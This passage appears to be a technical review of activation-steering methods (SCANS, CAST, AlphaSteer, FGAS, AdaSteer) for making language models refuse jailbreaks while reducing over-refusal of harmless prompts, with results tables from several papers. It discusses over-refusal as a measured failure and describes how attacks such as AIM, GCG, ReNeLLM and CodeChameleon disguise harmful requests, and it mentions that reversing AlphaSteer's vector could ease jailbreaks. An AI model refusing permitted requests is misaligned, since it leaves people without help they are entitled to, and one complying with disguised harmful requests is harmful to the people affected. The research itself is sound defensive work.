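The model and the classifier may also err on the same harmful prompts, because a disguise that fools the model may also fool a classifier that reads its hidden states. In that case B' is low among the prompts the classifier misses, and pushing the model toward compliance on them adds fewer harmful answers than the formula predicts, because the model would have answered most of them anyway. But the classifier is also less useful, since it mainly catches prompts the model would have refused without it.

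### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold flags more prompts, which raises both f and d. Cao and colleagues tried five thresholds on Llama-2-7B. The last row gives the results for the model without steering.

| Threshold | Safe XSTest refused | Unsafe XSTest refused | OKTest refused | TruthfulQA refused | AdvBench refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 3.6% | 71.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.1% |
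| 0.75 | 9.2% | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 99.3% |
| 0.70 | 33.2% | 99.5% | 8.3% | 5.7% | 99.6% |
| 0.65 | 46.0% | 99.5% | 33.7% | 10.5% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 65.2% | 100% | 50.0% | 25.2% | 100% |
| No steering | 58.0% | 100% | 53.7% | 5.1% | 100% |

Lowering the setting from 0.80 to 0.75 is a good trade on XSTest, because it adds 45 refusals of unsafe prompts and only 14 of safe ones. Lowering it again to 0.70 adds 12 refusals of unsafe prompts and 60 of safe ones, and going from 0.70 to 0.60 adds 1 and 80. The useful range is about as wide as the steps in the table, and the right setting for a new model or kind of prompt could easily lie outside it.

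At a threshold of 0.60, SCANS makes over-refusal on XSTest worse than without steering, because f has risen above B. On TruthfulQA, this already happens at 0.70, where the model refuses 5.7% of the questions, compared with 5.1% without steering. At that threshold, SCANS still removes a large part of the over-refusal on XSTest and most of it on OKTest. The model rarely refuses TruthfulQA's ordinary questions, so steering has few refusals to remove, and even a small false-alarm rate cancels the gain. Most of what people ask a chat model is presumably more like TruthfulQA than XSTest.

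The AdvBench column hardly changes because the classifier's reference vector comes from AdvBench commands, and nearly all the other AdvBench commands score above 0.80. This makes it risky to rely on AdvBench when choosing a threshold. Someone who tuned the threshold on AdvBench and OKTest would pick 0.80, and the model would then fail to refuse 29% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

### CAST, a gate that only adds refusals

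Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, describe the best-known one-way method, CAST. It uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v pushes the model toward refusal, and the condition vector c serves to decide whether to push at all:

h' = h + g·a·v

where g is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. To check the condition, CAST projects the hidden state h onto c and takes the cosine similarity between h and that projection. In the basic version, this works out to the size of the cosine between h and c with its sign removed. Lee and colleagues then apply a squashing function, tanh, to the projection, which they found more predictable.

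The vector c is the direction along which hidden states varied most across a set of 4,050 harmful prompts, generated to cover 45 categories of harm, and the ordinary instructions paired with them. Those instructions came from Alpaca, a large set of everyday requests. An automatic search over the first half of the model's layers picks the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that counts as harmful. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open chat model, the result was to use layer 7 and flag prompts whose similarity was below 0.048. CAST makes this check once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition holds, the push applies to every token of the reply.

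Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. They measured refusal rates with no push, with a push on every prompt and with CAST, and each group of three figures in the table gives those rates in that order. These rates are enough to work out the classifier's error rates from the one-way formula. For harmless prompts, f is the rise in refusals under CAST divided by the rise when every prompt gets the push. The same calculation on harmful prompts gives d.

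| Model | Harmless refused (%) | Implied f | Harmful refused (%) | Implied d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 0.0, 96.4, 2.2 | 2.3% | 45.8, 100, 90.7 | 83% |
| Danube 3 | 0.6, 46.0, 1.8 | 2.6% | 46.2, 77.1, 69.8 | 76% |
| OLMo SFT | 5.2, 89.6, 6.0 | 0.9% | 53.1, 93.3, 86.2 | 82% |
| Zephyr Beta | 0.2, 94.8, 6.8 | 7.0% | 35.8, 99.3, 88.2 | 83% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 1.0, 91.8, 2.4 | 1.5% | 19.3, 98.0, 83.3 | 81% |
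| Qwen 1.5 32B | 3.0, 80.6, 3.2 | 0.3% | 80.7, 84.4, 86.7 | over 100% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 2.4, 98.6, 3.0 | 0.6% | 25.8, 99.1, 83.3 | 78% |

The calculation gives plausible values for six of the seven models. It fails for Qwen 1.5 32B, which refused more harmful prompts under CAST than when every prompt got the push. For that model, a flagged prompt's chance of refusal must differ from the average, which violates the independence assumption.

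With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro went from refusing 19% of harmful prompts to refusing 83%, with only 1.4 points more over-refusal. This implies a detection rate, d, of around 80%. That is acceptable for CAST, since the missed prompts go to the ordinary model, but it would be poor for two-way steering, which would push the missed fifth of harmful prompts toward compliance.

Refusals of harmless prompts rose in all seven models, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, as the formula requires. There was little over-refusal to remove, because the unsteered models refused at most 5.2% of Alpaca's instructions, such as naming countries that use the euro.

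CAST in its standard form has no rule for removing refusals, but Lee and colleagues also show that it can remove them if someone reverses the sign of v for a chosen category of prompt. They combined these rules with rules that add refusals, a form of two-way steering, and found that this can weaken the added refusals because the rules may conflict. The categories were topics such as legal opinions and health advice, so the experiment doesn't show that CAST can find the harmless prompts within a dangerous-sounding topic.

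### False alarms on mathematics

The low values of f in those tests come from the same kind of prompt that Lee and colleagues had used to define "harmless". Two later papers tested CAST on other prompts and got much worse results. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave three models 100 questions each from two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH500. The models answered between 44% and 96% correctly without steering, but all three scored zero on both tests with CAST. Their plot of the condition values for Llama-3.1-8B shows most of the mathematics questions on the harmful side of the threshold.

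*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same result. On GSM8K, CAST cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 74.6% to 0.4% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 82.9% to 1.1%. Both groups were promoting rival methods, and a more careful choice of threshold might have avoided the worst of these losses. But Kwon and colleagues chose their threshold using the search procedure from the original paper, and that threshold flagged school arithmetic as dangerous.

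So f depends on both the classifier and the set of prompts. A classifier that learns to separate harmful requests from everyday instructions won't necessarily put an algebra problem on the correct side. The damage was smaller on XSTest. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, the share of safe prompts answered fell from 93.6% to 87.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.8% to 93.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, it fell by 2.4 to 5.6 points.

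AltSteer, Kwon and colleagues' own one-way method, flags a prompt if its last-token hidden state points along the refusal direction on average across all layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, this gate caught 76.5% of harmful prompts, and 95.9% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. A gate that read only a single layer caught 90.4% of harmful prompts, but only 74.3% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer gate flagged nearly every prompt.

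With AltSteer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.6% of safe XSTest prompts, the same share as without it. But AltSteer's gate would be a bad choice for a method that steers toward either refusal or compliance. The gate detects signs that the model is inclined to refuse, and over-refused prompts are likely to show those signs. It would therefore steer those prompts toward refusal and steer prompts that the model already answers toward compliance.

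### AlphaSteer, which shrinks the push on harmless prompts

Sheng and colleagues presented AlphaSteer at the ICLR conference in 2026. It has no threshold. A matrix D computes the push from the hidden state itself:

h' = h + a·D·h

D·h is meant to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector v for harmful ones. Sheng and colleagues compute v from harmful prompts alone, by taking the average hidden state for those the model refused and subtracting the average for those it answered. This should keep much of the difference between harmful and harmless content out of v.

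Sheng and colleagues get the first property from a null space, the set of directions at right angles to every vector in a collection. If all the rows of D lie in the null space of the harmless prompts' hidden states, D·h is zero for each of those prompts. To find suitable directions, they collect hidden states from about 14,000 harmless prompts and compute their eigenvectors, which are directions ranked by how strongly the hidden states extend along them. With more prompts than dimensions, there may be no direction at right angles to all the hidden states, so Sheng and colleagues treat the weakest 60% of directions as null. A matrix N keeps the part of a hidden state along those directions and discards the rest.

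The second property comes from linear regression. AlphaSteer fits a matrix W so that W·N·h is as close as possible to v across 2,000 harmful prompts, with a penalty on large entries, and then sets D = W·N. W has a closed-form solution. Fitting it for Llama-3.1-8B took 90 seconds, while training the model to refuse on the same data took 20 minutes.

The two-dimensional toy model shows both the appeal and the weak point. Its plain harmless prompts have hidden states of (1, 0) and (3, 0), so the null direction is the second coordinate. Its refusal vector is v = (3, 4), and a typical harmful state is (5, 4). The matrix that turns a second coordinate of 4 into v gives these pushes at strength 1:

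| Prompt | Hidden state | Push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | (5, 4) | v |
| Jailbreak | (4.5, 1) | 0.25·v |
| "Kill the lights" | (2, 4.5) | 1.125·v |
| "Annihilate the bed bugs" | (2, 2.5) | 0.625·v |
| Plain harmless request | (2, 0) | 0 |

The plain harmless request gets no push toward refusal. The lights question gets a larger push than the harmful request does, because the constraint protects only prompts that resemble the harmless examples. In two dimensions, adding the lights question to those examples would leave no null direction, so no prompt would get a push. A real model with 4,096 dimensions has far more room, but the harmless examples still need to cover enough kinds of prompt. When Sheng and colleagues cut the number of harmless examples from 14,000 to 3,000, the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 91.2% to 58%.

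With the full set, AlphaSteer raised the average defence success rate across seven types of jailbreak attack from about 50% to 92% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 21% to 97% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 25% to 98% on Gemma-2-9B. None of these attack types appeared in the data used to fit the matrix. Accuracy on mathematics improved or stayed within two points of the unsteered models.

Over-refusal got slightly worse on all three models. The share of safe XSTest prompts answered fell from 92.4% to 91.2% on Llama, from 97.2% to 95.6% on Qwen and from 82.0% to 79.2% on Gemma. XSTest may also understate the method's over-refusal. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) tested steering methods including CAST and AlphaSteer and found refusals of harmless prompts that were close to repaired jailbreaks.

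The share of directions treated as null works much like a threshold. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Directions treated as null | Jailbreaks refused | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 49% | 92.4% |
| 10% | 82% | 92.8% |
| 30% | 92% | 92.4% |
| 60% | 92% | 91.2% |
| 90% | 98% | 88.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 78.0% |

Even the most cautious setting beats the unsteered model on safe prompts by only 0.4 points, or one prompt in 250. A better null space can't improve much on this, because AlphaSteer's objective for a harmless prompt is to leave the hidden state unchanged. If that state leads to a refusal, the refusal stays. CAST leaves the state unchanged more directly, by setting g to zero.

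Removing those refusals would require a different objective, with a target such as −v for harmless prompts that the model refuses. Sheng and colleagues mention fitting the matrix to −v, but only as a way someone could misuse the method to make jailbreaks easier.

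## SCANS retested on newer models and on jailbreaks

In a paper for the July 2026 ACL conference, Luo and colleagues at Northeastern University in Shenyang compared SCANS with their own steering method on three small open models: Microsoft's Phi4-mini, Google's Gemma3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Unlike Cao and colleagues, they tested jailbreaks. SCANS stopped some of them, but it also made all three models refuse many more harmless prompts, which is the error it is meant to reduce.

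### Results on five attacks and four harmless test sets

The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a standard collection, and five published attacks disguised them. DRA hides a request and has the model reconstruct it, LogiBreak rewrites it in formal logic, and PAP adds persuasion. ReNeLLM nests the request in a task such as continuing a story, and CodeChameleon encrypts it and presents it as code. A judge from HarmBench, another jailbreak benchmark, decided whether each attack had worked.

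The figures are defence success rates in percent, without SCANS and then with it.

| Attack | Phi4-mini | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRA | 73 → 73 | 39 → 99 | 53 → 96 |
| LogiBreak | 69 → 69 | 20 → 89 | 25 → 25 |
| PAP | 75 → 81 | 55 → 78 | 52 → 85 |
| ReNeLLM | 57 → 57 | 36 → 67 | 39 → 41 |
| CodeChameleon | 58 → 58 | 70 → 70 | 51 → 51 |
| Average | 66.4 → 67.6 | 44.0 → 80.6 | 44.0 → 59.6 |

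SCANS was a fairly good defence on Gemma3-4B and almost useless on Phi4-mini, where only one score moved. The harmless test sets gave these results:

| Test | Phi4-mini | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 10.0% → 30.4% | 2.8% → 21.6% | 4.8% → 58.0% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 87.5% → 74.5% | 90.5% → 84.0% | 95.0% → 91.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 66.5% → 66.5% | 59.1% → 59.1% | 74.4% → 74.4% |
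| GSM8K accuracy | 89.3% → 89.3% | 84.7% → 84.7% | 91.3% → 91.3% |

GPT-4 judged the XSTest replies, and only full refusals counted against a model, so a stricter count would give higher refusal rates.

Luo and colleagues found that SCANS did worse on Qwen3-8B than Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical, two methods that push every prompt toward refusal without using a probe. SCANS led the model to refuse more of the safe XSTest prompts than either method did, and its average defence success rate was lower. With Jailbreak Antidote, the model refused 13.6% of the safe prompts and the average defence success rate was 91.2%. With Surgical, the figures were 17.6% and 62.0%.

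### Why over-refusal rose

When Cao and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B without steering, it refused 145 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts, so steering it away from refusal could remove many refusals. Phi4-mini refused only 25, Qwen3-8B 12 and Gemma3-4B 7, so steering had far fewer refusals to remove in these models.

False alarms still add refusals, because these models would otherwise have answered nearly all the safe prompts. SCANS added 51 refusals on Phi4-mini, 47 on Gemma3-4B and 133 on Qwen3-8B. If the extra refusals all came from flagged prompts, the classifier flagged at least 20% of the safe prompts on Phi4-mini, 19% on Gemma3-4B and 53% on Qwen3-8B, compared with about 11% on Llama-2-7B.

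*Beyond Shallow Alignment* also links the benefit of steering to how often the model refused beforehand. Steering a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B away from refusal cut its over-refusal on XSTest by 19.6 percentage points while its MMLU score stayed stable. The reduction was smaller for a Gemma model that had refused less to begin with.

A low starting rate explains why SCANS had little to gain, but not why the classifier raised so many false alarms. Cao and colleagues had suggested a threshold of around 0.75 for 7-billion-parameter models and between 0.6 and 0.75 for 13-billion-parameter ones, which offers little guidance for a new model family. Luo and colleagues list the layers, thresholds and strengths for their own method in an appendix but give none for SCANS, so a badly placed threshold could have caused part of the damage.

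### Signs that the test used one-way steering

SCANS left the MMLU and GSM8K scores exactly the same on all three models. Two-way steering should have changed them, because it also steers the model on exam questions, and it lowered all four models' MMLU scores in the original experiments. Seven of the 15 jailbreak scores also stayed the same and none fell, although pushing missed jailbreaks toward compliance should have lowered some of them.

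One-way steering would explain all of this. Luo and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, so a prompt that isn't steered gets the same reply as before. If the classifier flagged none of the GSM8K math problems, the score could not change. Two-way steering too weak to affect these answers is a less likely explanation, since steering toward refusal was strong enough to add 133 refusals on Qwen3-8B.

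The paper's description of SCANS fits this reading. Luo and colleagues class it as conditional steering, which they define with a switch that is 1 when a prompt triggers the refusal condition and 0 otherwise, with no setting of −1. In their appendix, several sample replies under SCANS share their wording with the unsteered ones. For example, Qwen3-8B gave the same opening with and without SCANS when asked how to "slay" a dance performance. One-way steering is still an inference from the scores, because the paper doesn't state which version of SCANS the experiments used.

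If the inference is right, the experiment did not test the part of SCANS that reduces over-refusal, which is steering toward answering. Adding it could have removed at most the refusals that the models made without steering. With the same classifier, over-refusal would still have been at least 20.4% on Phi4-mini, 18.8% on Gemma3-4B and 53.2% on Qwen3-8B, all far above the unsteered rates. Defence success would probably have been lower. Phi4-mini handled about two-thirds of the jailbreaks safely without steering, and two-way steering would have pushed it toward answering the ones the classifier missed.

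The unchanged scores also suggest that a better threshold would not have helped SCANS on Qwen3-8B. The classifier seems to have flagged few or none of the LogiBreak and CodeChameleon prompts, yet it flagged more than half of the safe XSTest prompts. It must therefore have rated many harmless questions as more harmful than real attacks. Lowering the threshold enough to catch those attacks would have flagged even more harmless questions.

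Some of the apparent refusals may be broken text. Phi4-mini under SCANS, when asked for a good way of "stealing the show" on stage, replied with an exclamation mark and an instruction to complete "the thought above". The judge is instructed to count a reply with no substantive answer as a full refusal. Steering too strongly can therefore raise both the measured over-refusal rate and the defence success rate, because nonsense is harmless.

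### A second retest, on 12 models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*, also compared SCANS with their own method. They borrowed settings from a similar model when Cao and colleagues had given none for the model being tested. The table below shows some of their results, without SCANS and then with it. The last column is the share of AdvBench's plain harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Safe XSTest refused | OR-Bench refused | AdvBench attacks that succeeded |
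| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 4B | 17.7% → 8.8% | 58.8% → 36.0% | 0.6% → 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19.3% → 13.8% | 55.4% → 40.1% | 0.2% → 6.4% |
| Phi-3.5 4B | 13.3% → 37.6% | 45.5% → 79.8% | 2.1% → 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.4% → 21.0% | 44.1% → 71.0% | 1.0% → 0.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.2% → 25.4% | 40.3% → 35.9% | 0.2% → 29.0% |

This looks like two-way steering, since SCANS made nine of the 12 models more likely to comply with plain harmful requests. Over-refusal on XSTest fell on three models and rose on nine. The three that improved had all refused more than 17% of the safe prompts without steering. The pattern was similar on OR-Bench, where SCANS reduced over-refusal on the four models with the highest starting rates but on only one of the other eight.

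The borrowed thresholds probably explain some of the worse results. The classifier seems to have flagged too many prompts on Phi-3.5 and Qwen3 8B and too few on Phi-4 4B, which reduced over-refusal there but let more harmful requests through. A misplaced threshold can't explain Qwen3 14B's results on XSTest and AdvBench, where over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests both rose sharply.

The two retests got opposite results on what appears to be the same Microsoft model. Luo and colleagues found that SCANS tripled over-refusal on Phi4-mini, while Zhang and colleagues found that it halved over-refusal on Phi-4 4B. They used different judges, which may explain why the unsteered rates differ (10.0% and 17.7%) but can't explain the opposite effects. Different settings are the more likely cause. Even a rerun on the original model can depart from the original method. *Just Enough Shifts*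 (2025) describes a rerun on Llama-2-7B that used the usual threshold and strength but a different source of harmful prompts. It also lists layers 10 to 31 as the ones to steer, whereas Cao and colleagues steered layers 10 to 20 and used the longer range only for classification.

### FGAS, which reads feed-forward outputs

Luo and colleagues blame the failures of earlier methods on what their classifiers read. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the layer adds both outputs to the hidden state it received:

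new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The hidden state is therefore a running total of everything earlier layers have added, which researchers call the residual stream. The feed-forward output contains only what one network has just added. Some researchers interpret these networks as a memory, where an input that matches a stored pattern retrieves the knowledge associated with it. Luo and colleagues argue that a disguised request for a bomb recipe should still match patterns about bombs, so the feed-forward output should reveal the request's intent better than the hidden state does.

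Their method, FGAS (FFN-Guided Activation Steering), works in these steps:

1. Average the feed-forward output at one layer over all the prompt's tokens.
2. Subtract the mean for the example prompts and keep the 96 directions along which those examples vary most. Call the result x.
3. Compute cos(x, H) − cos(x, B), where H is the average x for harmful examples and B is the average for harmless ones.
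4. If the difference is at or above a threshold, push the hidden state toward refusal. Otherwise leave it alone.

FGAS computes its two averages from 505 harmful examples from AdvBench and 505 harmless ones from Alpaca. Because the groups are equal in size and step 2 subtracts their common mean, B is exactly −H, and the score in step 3 equals 2·cos(x, H). FGAS therefore compares one cosine with one threshold, as SCANS does. The thresholds range from −0.04 to 0.03, so FGAS flags roughly any prompt on the harmful side of the midpoint between the two groups.

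A search over layers, numbers of directions and thresholds selected the combination that best separated AdvBench from Alpaca. This is fairer than choosing a threshold on XSTest, as Cao and colleagues did. On Qwen3-8B, FGAS reads the hidden state at layer 16 and steers at layer 21, so it makes its decision before it steers.

The table compares FGAS with CAST, the one-way method that reads the hidden state itself.

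| Model | Method | Defence success | Safe XSTest refused | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi4-mini | CAST | 97.6% | 21.2% | 64.5% | 89.0% |
| Phi4-mini | FGAS | 97.8% | 14.0% | 83.0% | 89.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | CAST | 98.6% | 4.4% | 66.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | FGAS | 97.4% | 3.6% | 86.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | CAST | 92.2% | 6.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | FGAS | 98.0% | 6.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

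FGAS stopped nearly all the jailbreaks and hardly changed mathematics scores. But like CAST, it raised over-refusal on every model, by 4.0 points on Phi4-mini, 0.8 on Gemma3-4B and 1.2 on Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval win rates fell by four to five points, so FGAS probably flagged some ordinary instructions too.

### Where to read the signal

CAST stopped almost as many jailbreaks as FGAS on two of the three models, so a classifier can detect these attacks from the residual stream. FGAS does better mainly on harmless prompts. But the two methods differ in much more than the signal they use, including how they compute the score and where they intervene in the model.

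Luo and colleagues ran a better test when they kept FGAS and changed only its input. On Qwen3-8B, feed-forward outputs gave better results than the residual stream, whether the latter was averaged over the same tokens or taken from the last token alone. This is direct evidence for their claim, though from a single model. Moving the threshold between −0.01 and 0.03 made little difference, which suggests a wide gap between the harmful and harmless prompts they tested.

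Work on other probes gives partial support. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect conversations about chemical and biological weapons, and scored them with a measure that gives extra weight to performance at low false-alarm rates. The best activations to probe depended on the subject and the model. For chemical weapons, feed-forward outputs beat the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 points on three models. For biology, attention outputs were best on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and feed-forward outputs did worse than the residual stream on the Llama model.

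In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) found that attention outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts better than feed-forward outputs did in all 36 models they examined, when averaged across layers. In safety-trained models, the feed-forward networks contributed more to making refusal words likely, especially in the last quarter of the layers. A probe on late feed-forward outputs might therefore detect a coming refusal instead of harm. FGAS reads middle layers, which should limit that risk. Weng and colleagues took their readings at a single token just before the reply, so their ranking may not apply to an average over the whole prompt.

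This averaging may matter as much as the choice of component. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a linear probe can read harmful intent from the residual stream in 12 models, with only 100 labelled examples of each kind. The direction found from the last token was nearly at right angles to the one found by taking maximum values across tokens. So poor results from one way of reading the residual stream don't show that the information is missing.

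FGAS's example prompts are also a concern. Its class averages come from AdvBench and Alpaca, and Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on this kind of pairing mostly learned phrasing and trigger words. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports on a different hidden-state probe, whose threshold blocked 1% of general instructions but 26% of a benchmark's harmless prompts. That probe caught 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 that an adaptive attack had rewritten. However, Luo and colleagues report that FGAS held up on two models against PAIR, an attack that revises its prompts in response to the model's replies.

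The retests did not include an over-refusal benchmark harder than XSTest. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector flagged almost no safe XSTest prompts, and over-refusal stayed at 2.0%. But on the hard OR-Bench subset, over-refusal was 46.3% when the same detector triggered steering and 47.5% when it triggered a fixed refusal message instead. The attack success rate was the same with either response.

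## AdaSteer, which takes two readings and sets two strengths

SCANS, CAST and FGAS each compare one score with one threshold, so a prompt just past the threshold gets the same push as one far beyond it. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, uses no threshold. It measures how far a prompt's hidden state lies from refusal and how harmful the prompt looks, and each reading sets the strength of a separate push. On two of the three main test models, it both stopped most jailbreaks and reduced over-refusal.

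### Two directions from three groups of prompts

AdaSteer starts with harmful prompts that the model refused, harmful prompts that it answered and harmless prompts that it answered. From the average last-token hidden state of each group, it computes two directions at every layer:

R = (mean of h over refused harmful prompts) − (mean of h over answered harmful prompts)

H = (mean of h over answered harmless prompts) − (mean of h over answered harmful prompts)

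R, the rejection direction, comes from two groups of harmful prompts, so the main difference between the groups should be whether the model refused. H, the harmfulness direction, comes from two groups of prompts that the model answered, so the main difference should be whether the request was harmful. Despite its name, H points toward harmlessness, so a higher reading along it means a safer prompt. AlphaSteer, which came out later in 2025 and shares three authors with AdaSteer, computes its refusal vector the same way as R.

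This is a better design than subtracting harmless prompts from harmful ones, which mixes harmfulness and refusal in one vector. The separation is probably imperfect, because the plain harmful requests that a safety-trained model answers are likely to be milder or vaguer than those it refuses. The harmless examples come from OR-Bench, whose prompts look toxic, so H is less likely to just detect alarming words than a direction built from TruthfulQA or Alpaca.

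Safety-trained models answer few plain harmful requests, and Zhao and colleagues used only 15 answered harmful examples for Llama-3.1-8B, 13 for Qwen2.5-7B and five for Gemma-2-9B. The other two groups were the same size for each model. Five examples are very few for estimating an average vector with thousands of dimensions, especially since both R and H depend on that average.

### From positions to strengths

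Call the mean hidden state of the answered harmful prompts m. AdaSteer measures a new prompt's position along each direction, starting from m:

p_R = (h − m)·R

p_H = (h − m)·H

Two straight lines then turn the positions into strengths:

s_R = w_R·p_R + b_R

s_H = w_H·p_H + b_H

Zhao and colleagues call this logistic regression, but the formulas are linear. The steering step is

h' = h + s_R·R + s_H·C

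where C is a compliance vector, meant to cancel the push toward refusal when the prompt is harmless.

To fit the lines, Zhao and colleagues worked in this order:

1. They took harmful prompts that the model answered and pushed each one toward refusal with increasing strength until the model refused.
2. They fitted the first line to the positions and the strengths needed. Prompts further from refusal needed a stronger push, so w_R is negative. They call this pattern the Rejection Law.
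3. With that push in place, they found OR-Bench prompts that the model wrongly refused, and raised the compliance strength until it answered.
4. They fitted the second line to those results. Safer prompts should get a stronger push toward compliance, so w_H should be positive. They call this the Harmfulness Law.
5. They adjusted both lines with a grid search on a validation set.

The validation set combined the remaining prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset with four popular jailbreak templates from a public website, including BetterDAN and Evil Confidant. AdaSteer therefore needs some jailbreaks for tuning, unlike SCANS. None of the four templates appeared in the final tests, although one test attack, AIM, is a hand-written template from the same website.

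Finally, AdaSteer clips both strengths, replacing any value outside a set range with the nearest limit. Without limits, a prompt at an extreme position would get a push large enough to break the model's output.

AdaSteer reads each position at a single layer (on Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 for p_R and layer 13 for p_H), but it applies the push at all layers and to every token. The model must therefore process at least part of the prompt before steering can begin. This adds modestly to generation time. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports an increase of 8.7% to 10.1% for an adapted version of AdaSteer on the same three model families.

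### Two readings but one line of movement

The ninth equation in *AdaSteer* defines the compliance vector. In the notation used here, it is

C = R Rᵀ H

Rᵀ H is the dot product of R and H, which is a single number. Call it k. Then C = k·R, and the steering step becomes

h' = h + s_R·R + s_H·k·R = h + (s_R + k·s_H)·R

So the compliance vector is a multiple of the rejection direction. AdaSteer uses two readings to choose how far to move the hidden state along R, toward or away from refusal. At every layer, it moves the state along H only to the extent that H overlaps with R.

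The sentence introducing the equation describes C as a projection of the harmfulness direction along itself, which looks like a slip because that would leave the direction unchanged. Canesse and colleagues, who reimplemented AdaSteer, describe C as the projection of H onto R and give the same formula. A standard projection would also divide by the squared length of R, but that changes only the length of C.

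The toy model from earlier shows how two readings can help even if there is only one line of movement. Take the plain harmful request (5, 4) as the refused harmful example, the jailbreak (4.5, 1) as the answered harmful one, and the plain harmless request (2, 0) as the answered harmless one. This gives R = (0.5, 3), H = (−2.5, −1) and k = −4.25. Suppose s_R = 0.3 − 0.02·p_R and s_H = 0.04·p_H, where neither strength can go below zero. As before, the model refuses when the score is above 4.

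| Prompt | p_R | p_H | s_R | s_H | Net push | Score after the push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | 9.25 | −4.25 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.12·R | 6.5, refuses |
| Jailbreak | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.30·R | 4.3, refuses |
| "Kill the lights" | 9.25 | 2.75 | 0.115 | 0.11 | −0.35·R | 3.8, answers |
| "Annihilate the bed bugs" | 3.25 | 4.75 | 0.235 | 0.19 | −0.57·R | 1.7, answers |
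| Plain harmless request | −4.25 | 7.25 | 0.385 | 0.29 | −0.85·R | −1.1, answers |

The plain harmful request and the lights question have the same rejection position, so no rule based on p_R alone could treat them differently. The second reading differs between them, and the model handles all five prompts correctly.

The toy also has a negative k, so a positive s_H pushes away from refusal. The formula doesn't guarantee a negative k. R and H both start from m, and k is negative only if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. If the three group averages were equally far apart, the angle would be 60 degrees, k would be positive and the "compliance" vector would push toward refusal. A small sample adds to the problem, because any error in m shifts R and H in the same way and makes k more positive. Zhao and colleagues choose the direction by trial. They add C with a positive strength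 and reverse C if the model doesn't become more compliant.

In a real model, R, H and k differ from layer to layer, but AdaSteer uses the same two strengths at every layer. The two strengths would act as a single strength if k were the same throughout. When k varies, the compliance push is relatively stronger in some layers than in others, so C is not quite the same as a rejection vector with its sign reversed.

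### Why the rejection reading fails on Llama-3.1

The tests covered seven kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. AIM tells the model to play an adviser with no morals. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to write a readable jailbreak, and GCG searches for an often unreadable string of tokens to add to the request. Cipher and Jailbroken encode the request, and Multilingual translates it into a language that is rare in training data. The seventh is ReNeLLM, the nested-task attack that Luo and colleagues also used.

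These are the average positions and strengths on Llama-3.1-8B, for prompts that the model answered without steering:

| Prompts | Rejection position | Rejection strength | Harmfulness position | Compliance strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| Cipher | −72.2 | 0.20 | −12.8 | 0.10 |
| AIM | −71.8 | −0.21 (probably a misprint) | −17.5 | 0.02 |
| Multilingual | −68.9 | 0.17 | −14.7 | 0.07 |
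| ReNeLLM | −65.1 | 0.13 | −25.6 | −0.11 |
| Jailbroken | −63.8 | 0.14 | −15.4 | 0.05 |
| GCG | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
| AlpacaEval (harmless) | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |
| OKTest (harmless) | −45.6 | 0.08 | 15.0 | 0.30 |
| XSTest (harmless) | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |

GCG jailbreaks and safe XSTest prompts get the same rejection strength, 0.08. No line that sets a higher strength for prompts further from refusal can fix this, because GCG jailbreaks lie closer to refusal than any of the harmless sets. Any such line will give the average harmless prompt at least as high a strength as the average GCG jailbreak.

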